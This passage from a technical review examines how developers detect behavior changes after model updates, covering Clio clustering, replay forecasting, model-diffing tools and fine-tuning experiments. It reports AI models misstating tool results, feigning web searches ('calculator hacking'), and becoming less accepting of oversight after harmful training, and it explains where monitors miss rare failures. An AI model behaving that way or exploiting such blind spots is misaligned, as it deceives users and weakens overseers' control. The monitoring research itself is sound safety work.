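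Bajaj also describes a bug in TRL, a popular open-source library for this kind of training. With one setting switched on, the GRPO code used a single average for the whole response instead of a separate probability ratio for each token, which distorted a correction to the KL term. Bajaj reports that loss, reward and benchmark scores all looked normal, and that a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. The case shows that the code that handles KL can itself be wrong. It is weaker evidence that the bug did serious harm without affecting the curves, because Bajaj doesn't measure how much it changed the trained models, and the curves would also look normal if it had little effect on behavior.

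### What a separate evaluation adds

A second reward model can show that training has begun to exploit quirks of the first, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. It can also expose a flipped sign if its score doesn't pass through the faulty code. It is much less useful when both reward models were trained on the same flawed judgments.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into that problem with their summaries. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The model trained on 60,000 human comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Checking for copying is quick, and the team suspected that some labelers used it as a shortcut for judging accuracy. A second reward model fitted to the labelers' choices would presumably have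 given those summaries high scores as well.

Measurements that didn't depend on the labelers gave different results. The team counted how many sentences the model copied from the source. They also used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. The model scored lower on ROUGE than one trained directly on those summaries (11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit posts, 28.7 against 31.1 on news). But the copying was not clearly a fault. In small samples that the researchers checked themselves, the copying model was accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, against 8 and 19 for the other model. The separate measures showed what had changed, but people still had to judge whether the change was a problem.

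Held-out benchmarks are better at catching severe damage. Lambert advises watching scores that post-training normally hardly moves, such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These scores often drop by 10 to 20 points when something is badly broken. How well benchmarks detect smaller changes depends on how much scores vary between repeated runs. In data from the Olmo 3 project, repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A one-point drop between two checkpoints therefore stands out on MMLU, but even a four-point drop on GPQA could be chance.

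Small evaluations are noisier still. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking of models changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

Bajaj observes that teams often skip the gold-standard evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint. An overnight run like the one in 2019 would then finish before anyone saw the result. Running a small evaluation at every saved checkpoint would catch a collapse sooner, but it could still miss rare habits. A habit that spreads from 1% to 5% of responses can lower a benchmark score by at most four points, even if it makes every affected answer wrong, and a stylistic habit may not lower it at all.

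## Can clustering real conversations show that behavior moved after an update?

The checks described so far use prompts that a developer chose. If an update changes a deployed model's behavior, users' conversations also contain evidence of the change. Users send millions of prompts, so staff cannot read every conversation, and for privacy reasons they should not read most of them. Some companies therefore use software that sorts the conversations into clusters and shows analysts only a description of each cluster. Comparing the clusters from before and after an update can reveal a change, but the update may not be the cause, because the users, the season and the product often change at the same time.

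### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic runs on conversations with its Claude models. It works in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in which language, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. Each answer is called a facet. For open-ended questions, the instructions forbid personal details and all proper nouns.
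2. An embedding model turns one facet, usually the user's request, into a vector of 768 numbers. The k-means algorithm then places *k* centers among the vectors and assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model grades the descriptions for privacy, and the system removes any that could identify a person or a small group.
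5. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, level by level, until a few dozen remain at the top. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree and can see how a cluster's makeup has changed over time.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

The choice of facet determines what the clusters can show. Clusters built from users' requests group conversations by what people wanted, so they would look the same if a model started flattering everyone. To detect the flattery, an analyst would have to think of it in advance, as with a word list, and add a question about the responses, such as whether the assistant praised the user's work.

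### Accuracy and privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate, and most of the failures were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the requests. Across 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. The concern scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores.

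To test the whole pipeline, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio clustered them without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, which the team attributes partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material.

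These tests measure how well Clio recovers broad topics from synthetic text. None of them compared two sets of conversations that differed by a known amount, so the results include no false positive rate or estimate of Clio's power to detect change.

In the privacy test, a prompted model graded material from 5,000 real conversations and found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The same grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But these protections depend on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could defeat them in a local copy of Clio and recover the medical history from up to 65% of targeted synthetic chats. According to the paper, Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and opened a pilot for outside researchers in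 August 2026. The pilot's auditors reported that they could not reidentify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

### Launches, elections and safety classifiers

Anthropic has used Clio when it thought surprises were likely. After the October 2024 release of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, staff clustered the conversations in which it did so. In the months before that year's US elections, they used a model to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then reviewed the clusters. Most of the election activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid. In another case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together.

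All of this work examined what people did with a model, and none of it compared the model with its predecessor. The team's check on its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations, comes closer to a comparison. For each cluster in a set of 500,000 conversations, the team calculated the average concern score and the share of conversations the classifiers flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to classifier errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The same approach would work for an update, by plotting the older model's refusal rate in each cluster against the newer model's.

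### Later systems and the cost of formal privacy

Smaller teams can now cluster their own logs. Kura is an open-source library modeled on Clio. In *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, Phylliida (2025) announced a replication of Clio that runs on local models and demonstrated it with Qwen 3 8B on about 400,000 conversations.

*Urania*, by Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), addresses the privacy problem with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output. Adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Urania adds random noise when it places the cluster centers, counts the conversations in each cluster and picks each cluster's keywords. A model then writes each cluster's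 description from the keywords alone.

The team ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chat logs. The table gives the share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania also found.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 under the weakest privacy guarantee to about 300 under the strongest. Tightening ε for clustering from 10 to 8 reduced the number of clusters by only 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu, Cohen and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, although they could not tell which. A judging model preferred Urania's descriptions to the other system's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when it scored the descriptions separately, both systems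 averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Even the strictest setting gives a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Its ε values, including 1 for the cluster sizes, add up to 4, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 55. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, not everything one person wrote.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on image-generation prompts. *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as a baseline for newer work with formal guarantees.

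### Comparing the same clusters before and after

An analyst comparing two periods has to use the same clusters for both. Conversation types overlap, so k-means draws somewhat arbitrary boundaries, and two separate runs could split the same traffic in different places. A topic's share might then appear to grow only because a boundary moved. The analyst can instead keep the centers from the older period and assign each new conversation to the nearest one. Conversations far from every center need to be checked separately, since a new kind of use would otherwise be counted as part of an old cluster.

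A summary of a whole conversation partly reflects what the model said, so an update could move conversations from one cluster to another even if users still asked for the same things. Clustering only the user's first message prevents this. Sampling can cause a similar problem because one of Clio's two sampling methods draws model outputs at random, which gives long conversations more weight. If a new model asked more follow-up questions about symptoms, medical conversations would get longer and their share of the sample would rise, even if no more people asked about their health. Drawing whole conversations at random avoids this.

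With the clusters fixed, the analyst compares their shares of traffic and then the model's behavior inside each one. Suppose that 80% of conversations are about coding and 20% about medicine, and that the older model refuses 1% of coding requests and 10% of medical ones. Its overall refusal rate is 2.8%. After an update, the medical share grows to 30% and the newer model refuses only 7% of medical requests. The overall rate is still 2.8%, so a monitor that watches only the total would miss the change. If *s* and *r* are a cluster's share and refusal rate before the update, and *s′* and *r′* are the values after it, then

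change in overall rate = Σ (s′ − s) × r + Σ s′ × (r′ − r)

Here the changed traffic adds 0.9 percentage points and the changed behavior subtracts 0.9.

The size of the clusters limits what this comparison can detect. In the simplified copy of Clio, clusters averaged about 150 conversations. According to the earlier table of refusal rates, comparing that many from each period would detect a rise from 2% to 10% but would usually miss one from 2% to 5%. A cluster that size would have to grow by about a third to have an 80% chance of triggering an alarm about its share of traffic. Testing thousands of clusters requires a stricter threshold, so changes would have to be even larger to be detected. Clusters higher in the hierarchy provide larger samples but average over more kinds of request.

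### What else changes along with the model

Shifts in users and news can distort a single cluster, just as they distort live logs as a whole. During a flu outbreak, for example, medical questions may be easier or harder to answer than usual. The effects of product changes are especially hard to separate from those of new weights, because a company may ship a new system prompt or tool on the same day.

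*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how much rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT varied from week to week while one model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models. Changes between models were larger only above the 75th percentile. The team cautions that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks. Given this much week-to-week variation, a simple before-and-after comparison could attribute a large jump to a new model with some confidence, but not a typical change.

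Random assignment deals with most of these confounders. The company gives each account either the old model or the new one by chance, during the same weeks, so that news, seasons and new arrivals affect both groups equally on average. A rollout that starts with paying customers is not random. The assignment has to be by account, and the statistics should treat the account as the unit, because somebody who got a bad answer yesterday may ask differently today. Random assignment also captures how people react to the new model, but it exposes some of them to faults that nobody has measured yet.

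A company can avoid exposing users to the new model by sending each live prompt to both models and showing only the old model's answer. Because both models receive the same prompts, the analyst can use paired tests such as McNemar's. Neither this method nor a replay of stored prompts can show how users would have reacted to the new answers, but a developer can run a replay without involving the live service.

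### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Williams and colleagues published such a replay for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the response. They then used a grading model to check for 20 known kinds of misbehavior, without any clustering. After each release, they ran the same graders on live traffic to check the replay's forecasts. The data cover about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, and exclude business customers and conversations with attached files.

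Some forecasts were very good. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented the results of its tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the actual figure was 207. When a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right 84% of the time. On categories of disallowed content, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

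Other forecasts were far off. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The replay predicted fewer than 2 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35. The replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Over all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

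To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the model and the users' messages matched the live service, any remaining difference in the results came from how the replay ran the model. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's changed the estimates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Between these two releases, changes in what users asked therefore affected the forecasts less than differences between the replay and the production software. A developer planning a replay can run the same test on the current model before trusting results for a new one.

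Outside researchers can try a rougher version with public data. Estimates from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

The project also included an automated audit for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. The team assumed that the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% should occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 conversations and has a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times. The only evidence for the assumption is that the audit, when run retrospectively, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

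### What a minimum cluster size hides

Clio drops small clusters because a description of, say, three people's conversations could reveal who they are. A rare failure also produces a small cluster, so Clio drops that too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, including a single case of extreme misuse.

Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. If OpenAI's audit had needed 50 cases instead of ten, the lowest rate it could reliably detect in 700,000 conversations would have risen from 0.003% to 0.01%. That figure assumes that all the cases end up in one cluster. When conversations are clustered by what users request, a failure that can occur on any topic is scattered among the clusters. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million conversations would contain about 100 cases. Spread over thousands of clusters,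 they would leave most with none and few with more than one. Requiring a minimum number of accounts also filters out a failure that happens repeatedly to the same person.

Clio's other privacy layers remove evidence too. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Perplexity's endpoint kept naming the same publisher, which was one sign of a problem. Clio would lose this clue in its first step, because its summaries leave out proper nouns. The privacy filter can also remove clusters about public figures, where a new tendency to invent facts about a politician would be easiest to see. Topic may also be the wrong way to divide conversations. OpenAI's goblin habit, for example, was concentrated among users of one personality setting.

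Anthropic handles the conflict by restricting access. For safety investigations, it turns off the size threshold and the privacy filter and can trace results back to accounts, but only a few authorized staff may see those results. It also keeps the number of clusters secret, because an abuser who knew it could estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Differential privacy could harm detection less than a minimum cluster size would, if the clusters already exist. Liu, Cohen and colleagues name the private placement of cluster centers as a primary cause of Urania's losses. A developer who keeps the centers from an earlier run needs to add noise only to the new counts. At ε = 1, Urania's setting for cluster sizes, that noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, while chance alone moves the size of a 150-conversation cluster by about 12. A published count of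 ten failures would still be informative. But protecting a person who took part in 20 of the conversations would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28, enough to hide those ten failures.

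## Can software say in words what changed?

A low p-value shows that two checkpoints produce different text, but not whether the newer one has become ruder, more verbose or worse at arithmetic. Somebody has to read the responses to find out, as Gao and colleagues did with Perplexity's endpoint.

Reading outputs is slow, and people don't agree on what to look for. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people judge sets of model outputs, had no common measure of variation in text. They based their impressions on anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The participant wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar.

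A language model can do much of this reading. Most tools of this kind have one model propose a description of the difference, then have a second model check it against more responses.

### Earlier tools

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had GPT-3 read five texts from each of two collections and complete a sentence about how the second collection differed. Because five texts are a small sample, a second model checked each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts. The team tested this on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. The best system's top five answers included one close to the human description in 76% of cases, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 without special training or the checking step.

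*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models, using written summaries of how a model performs on a particular skill or topic. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared two models' responses to the same prompts. GPT-4o proposed scales such as "formal to friendly", and two judging models decided which response in each pair ranked higher on each scale. A simple classifier using these scores could tell Llama 3 70B's responses from GPT-4's with 80% accuracy.

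VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges barely agree or the models' scores barely differ, but its cutoffs don't depend on the sample size. With 400 pairs and no ties, a scale on which the models don't differ at all would pass the cutoff for score differences about a third of the time.

VibeCheck can also miss important differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that GPT-3.5 invented facts and took questions too literally. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the GPT model proposing the scales overlooked these faults because it shares them.

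### Proposing a description and testing it blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added a stricter statistical test. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Group the prompts into contexts, either by embedding or by using a dataset's own categories. The team used 135 categories of statements about personality and values (Persona), 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 50 groups of unfinished Wikipedia sentences (BOLD).
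2. Have both checkpoints respond to the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Set aside some prompts, with all their responses, for the test.
3. For each context, show GPT-5 20 responses from each checkpoint and ask for a description of the difference in at most 100 words, with more attention to content than to style.
4. Show a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the description and one held-out response, without revealing which checkpoint wrote it. The model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the older checkpoint.
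5. Use a Mann-Whitney test to check whether the older checkpoint's responses get higher scores.
6. Apply a correction for testing many descriptions at once, and keep those that pass.

GPT-5 then sorts the surviving descriptions into themes for people to read.

The Mann-Whitney test compares every score from one checkpoint with every score from the other. Suppose three responses from the older checkpoint score 80, 60 and 40, and three from the newer one score 70, 30 and 20. The older checkpoint scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. A description that doesn't distinguish the checkpoints would give an AUC of about 0.5.

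With *N* held-out responses, half from each checkpoint, the standard error of a useless description's AUC is about 1/√(3N). For 120 responses, this is 0.053, so a description needs an AUC of about 0.59 to pass a single test at the 5% level. For 400 responses, the threshold falls to about 0.55. The correction in the last step raises both thresholds.

### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could recover a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They tested 36 personas, each in four runs with fresh samples. They excluded the context that asked directly about the persona's trait, leaving 35 on other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each validated description named the trait.

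At least one description did so in all 144 runs. On average, 65% of the unrelated contexts produced a match. Almost every context yielded a validated description, with a mean AUC of 0.94.

The perfect recovery rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because one match among 35 descriptions counts as success. If the judge wrongly accepted just 3% of descriptions, it would find a false match in about two thirds of runs. A 3% error rate could not explain a 65% match rate across contexts.

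The rate varied widely around that average. Wanting to influence the world appeared in 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express it even when instructed to. Support for gun rights appeared in 46%, and the team says it appears only when prompts are on related subjects.

The judge was about as reliable as a person. On a sample of 60 descriptions, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77%, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. But all three gave the same verdict on only 41 of the 60, so the 65% figure depends partly on what counts as a match.

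The personas were also easy to spot. When a prompt asked about same-sex attraction, the ordinary model answered that as an AI it had no personal opinions, while the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas. A description could separate these responses just by noting that one model answered as an AI and the other as a person. Descriptions that missed the planted trait still had a mean AUC of 0.90. According to Pope and colleagues, they usually named a related but vaguer trait. These results don't show how well the pipeline would detect the effects of a faulty reward, which may be much smaller than those of an explicit instruction to adopt a persona.

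### Distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning

The team also tested three changes to model weights. The first was distillation, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1. The second changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing the weights directly. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, which the team compared with the original. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

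| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model kept to the question and reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently and favored human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired this from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on human feedback. A yes-or-no benchmark would have missed some of the change. The distilled model's agreement with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a description of how it discussed them had an AUC of 0.90. The original gave blunt answers mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled model analyzed the terms one by one.

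Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One of the ten edits made the model answer that a man named Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then tended to digress into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and in one context it described entertainers as exiles and political prisoners. The description of that behavior had an AUC of 0.88 in that context and 0.56 in others, so the change was mostly local. The model also began to answer personal questions in the style of a psychological questionnaire.

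The team also reports that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception, but the evidence is weaker. The descriptions of its attitudes to deception and to escaping a sandbox each had an AUC of only 0.58. On the yes-or-no benchmark, the average shift across all 135 categories was 0.015.

After unlearning, the model left more of BOLD's sentences unfinished, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors. None of the BOLD descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the pipeline found side effects without using prompts aimed at the original change. The effect was small; the highest AUC was 0.64.

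On the Persona prompts, GPT-5 still wrote a description of the unlearned model for all 135 categories, but all of them failed the blind test. According to one, the original was more straightforwardly utilitarian. A reader could easily have believed this without the test, but the description's AUC was 0.54.

Pope and colleagues conclude that the pipeline does not report false differences when there is no effect. The result is encouraging, but unlearning had changed the weights, so they did not test the pipeline on two identical models.

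### What a validated description means

A description is validated if it helps a model guess which checkpoint wrote a response, so a long description can pass because of one accurate clue even if other parts are false. GPT-5 also tends to combine several differences in one description. When the team condensed the description of the narcissism responses by hand, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75. The themes are easier to read than the descriptions, but the pipeline doesn't test the themes separately.

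The results also depend on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, an average of 29.3 descriptions per prompt set passed when Qwen did the scoring, compared with 16.7 for GPT-5 nano and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three found the most differences for distillation and the fewest for unlearning. A team comparing these counts across updates should use the same scoring model each time.

Rare habits are hard to find this way. If an update raises a habit from 1% to 5% of responses in some context, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 responses GPT-5 reads from the newer checkpoint contains it. Even if GPT-5 notices the habit and describes it perfectly, the AUC can't exceed 0.52. Grouping the prompts helps when a habit is concentrated in one context. If the habit reaches half the responses there, the AUC can be as high as about 0.75, but only if the developer's prompts include that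 context.

Writing and testing a description cost about $0.09 per context in API fees, or roughly $18 for all 200 contexts. The comparison also needs tens of thousands of responses. Pope and colleagues recommend it for audits after a change rather than for live monitoring.

### Comparing interpretable features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare responses using a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a model to describe each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the responses, whichever model wrote them. The analyst calculates the share of responses in each set that activate each feature and looks for the largest differences. This is like counting words, but with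 about 61,500 labeled concepts that nobody has to choose in advance. Generating descriptions this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as using language models alone.

The method found a verbal habit that Tülu 3 had learned from its fine-tuning data. In 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model repeated the phrase, even on some coding questions. A language model asked to look for such correlations did not find this one.

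*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an improved version of VibeCheck's approach. Both methods examined responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judging model checked the resulting descriptions on 500 others. The two were about equally accurate. The feature method tended to name specific tokens, such as the characters that draw a table, while the language model tended to describe the broader habit.

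Both methods found undocumented differences between the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A direct count confirmed that tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. Both methods also detected harmful advice from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One description of that behavior applied to only 3.4% of the held-out pairs, but it identified the right model in all of them. The feature method missed that the fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, which a length count would have shown.

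In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected this hidden assumption. It did appear when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 responses each from the original and fine-tuned models on those 57 prompts and found no significant difference. The judge was also inconsistent, labeling the phrase "especially for women" in packing advice as a sign of the assumption in one response and as neutral in another.

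Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have found the assumption. Developers have this access to their own checkpoints. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features directly to look for behavior that nobody thought to test, but calls this a first step that needs rigorous validation by other methods.

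## How sensitive are these checks to a subtly corrupted objective?

A few samples would have exposed the 2019 sign bug, but a subtler fault might change only one response in a hundred, or only the answers to one kind of question. The number of responses a test needs depends on how rare the changed responses are and how they are spread across the prompts.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that after an update a model gives a corrupted response with probability *f* and otherwise behaves as before. If P is the older checkpoint's output distribution and C is the distribution of corrupted responses, the newer checkpoint's distribution is

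Q = (1 − f) P + f C

MMD is the distance between the average features of two sets of responses, where the kernel defines the features. The average for Q lies a fraction *f* of the way from the average for P to the average for C. The distance therefore shrinks by *f*, and its square by *f*²:

MMD²(P, Q) = f² × MMD²(P, C)

When nothing has changed, the noise in an estimate of MMD² falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of responses from each checkpoint. To keep the signal above the noise, *n* has to grow as 1/*f*², where *f* is the fraction of responses the corruption affects. Detecting a corruption that is ten times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as many responses. The same scaling applies to the K-S test and the classifier test.

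Comparing responses prompt by prompt makes corruption easier to detect if it is concentrated in certain prompts. Suppose a fraction *f* of the prompts now always get corrupted responses and the rest are unaffected. The kernel that Gao and colleagues use compares only responses to the same prompt, so the test in effect averages MMD² over the prompts. Each affected prompt contributes its full MMD², so the average falls only in proportion to *f*. With a fixed set of prompts, detecting corruption that affects a tenth as many of them takes about ten times as many responses per prompt.

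This reduction comes from collecting more responses per prompt. If the tester adds prompts instead, the noise falls only with the square root of their number, and the hundredfold increase is needed again. But a small set of prompts may miss the fault. If the fault affects 1% of prompts, a random set of 25 has a 78% chance of including no affected prompts.

Counting a known behavior takes far fewer responses. If the older checkpoint never shows the behavior, finding six cases in the newer checkpoint's responses and none in an equal number from the older one gives a p-value of about 0.03. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases, a tester needs about 7.9/*f* responses from each checkpoint, where *f* is the fraction of the newer checkpoint's responses that show the behavior.

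The table compares the three situations. With 10 responses per prompt, the Hamming test reached a median power of 77.4% on changes that affected the whole output distribution. The first two columns of results use that sample size as their starting point and assume that the corruption would be equally easy to detect if it also affected the whole distribution.

| Share affected | Responses per prompt, corruption spread over all prompts | Responses per prompt, corruption confined to some prompts | Total responses per checkpoint, counting a known behavior |
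|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 7,900 |

Counting the responses that show a specific behavior works better than a general test because the count isn't affected by ordinary variation in wording, which adds noise to the general test. This advantage depends on the behavior normally having a rate near zero. If 1% of the older checkpoint's responses already show the behavior, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 163,000 responses from each checkpoint.

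### Known doses of harmful training

A developer doesn't know what share of responses a fault will affect. Kaplan studied how the amount of corruption in training affects the change in behavior by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on sets of 6,000 medical questions. Each set had subtly harmful answers to a chosen share of the questions and correct answers to the rest. For Qwen, the share of harmful answers ranged from 1% to 100%. Kaplan corrupted training examples rather than a reward, so the experiment is only an analogy for objective corruption.

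The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on correct advice alone. Even this fine-tuning lowered the rate at which Qwen refused harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning switched off, and Llama's by 19 points. If the baseline had been the original models, that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful examples.

Three sets of questions measured behavior:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need (30 questions, each in six paraphrases).
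- **Oversight:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, also in six paraphrases).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 single questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark).

Llama 3.3 70B labeled each answer as aligned or not. Its labels matched the reviewers' for 96% of the answers that took a clear position, but one of the two reviewers was an AI assistant, and Kaplan checked only 20 of the 60 sampled answers.

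For the null test, every version of each model answered every question twice. The two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests, in line with a 5% false positive rate.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives examples in percentage points.

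| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because it gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. The labeling model contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better labeling model.

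Averaging over several kinds of behavior also dilutes changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on harmful advice alone lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16. The average over all seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4. If the other five dimensions had not changed, an equally weighted average would have fallen by about 5 points, which is inside that interval. The run was therefore too small for the average to reveal two large shifts.

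### A change that appeared only with reasoning off

The table gives the numbers behind Kaplan's finding that reasoning hid the change in Qwen. It shows how far self-interest scores shifted relative to the correct-advice model and what share of new medical questions got a harmful answer.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
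|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the first detectable shift came at the 90% dose. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 90%, 95% and 99% doses had one training run each, though the three runs agreed.

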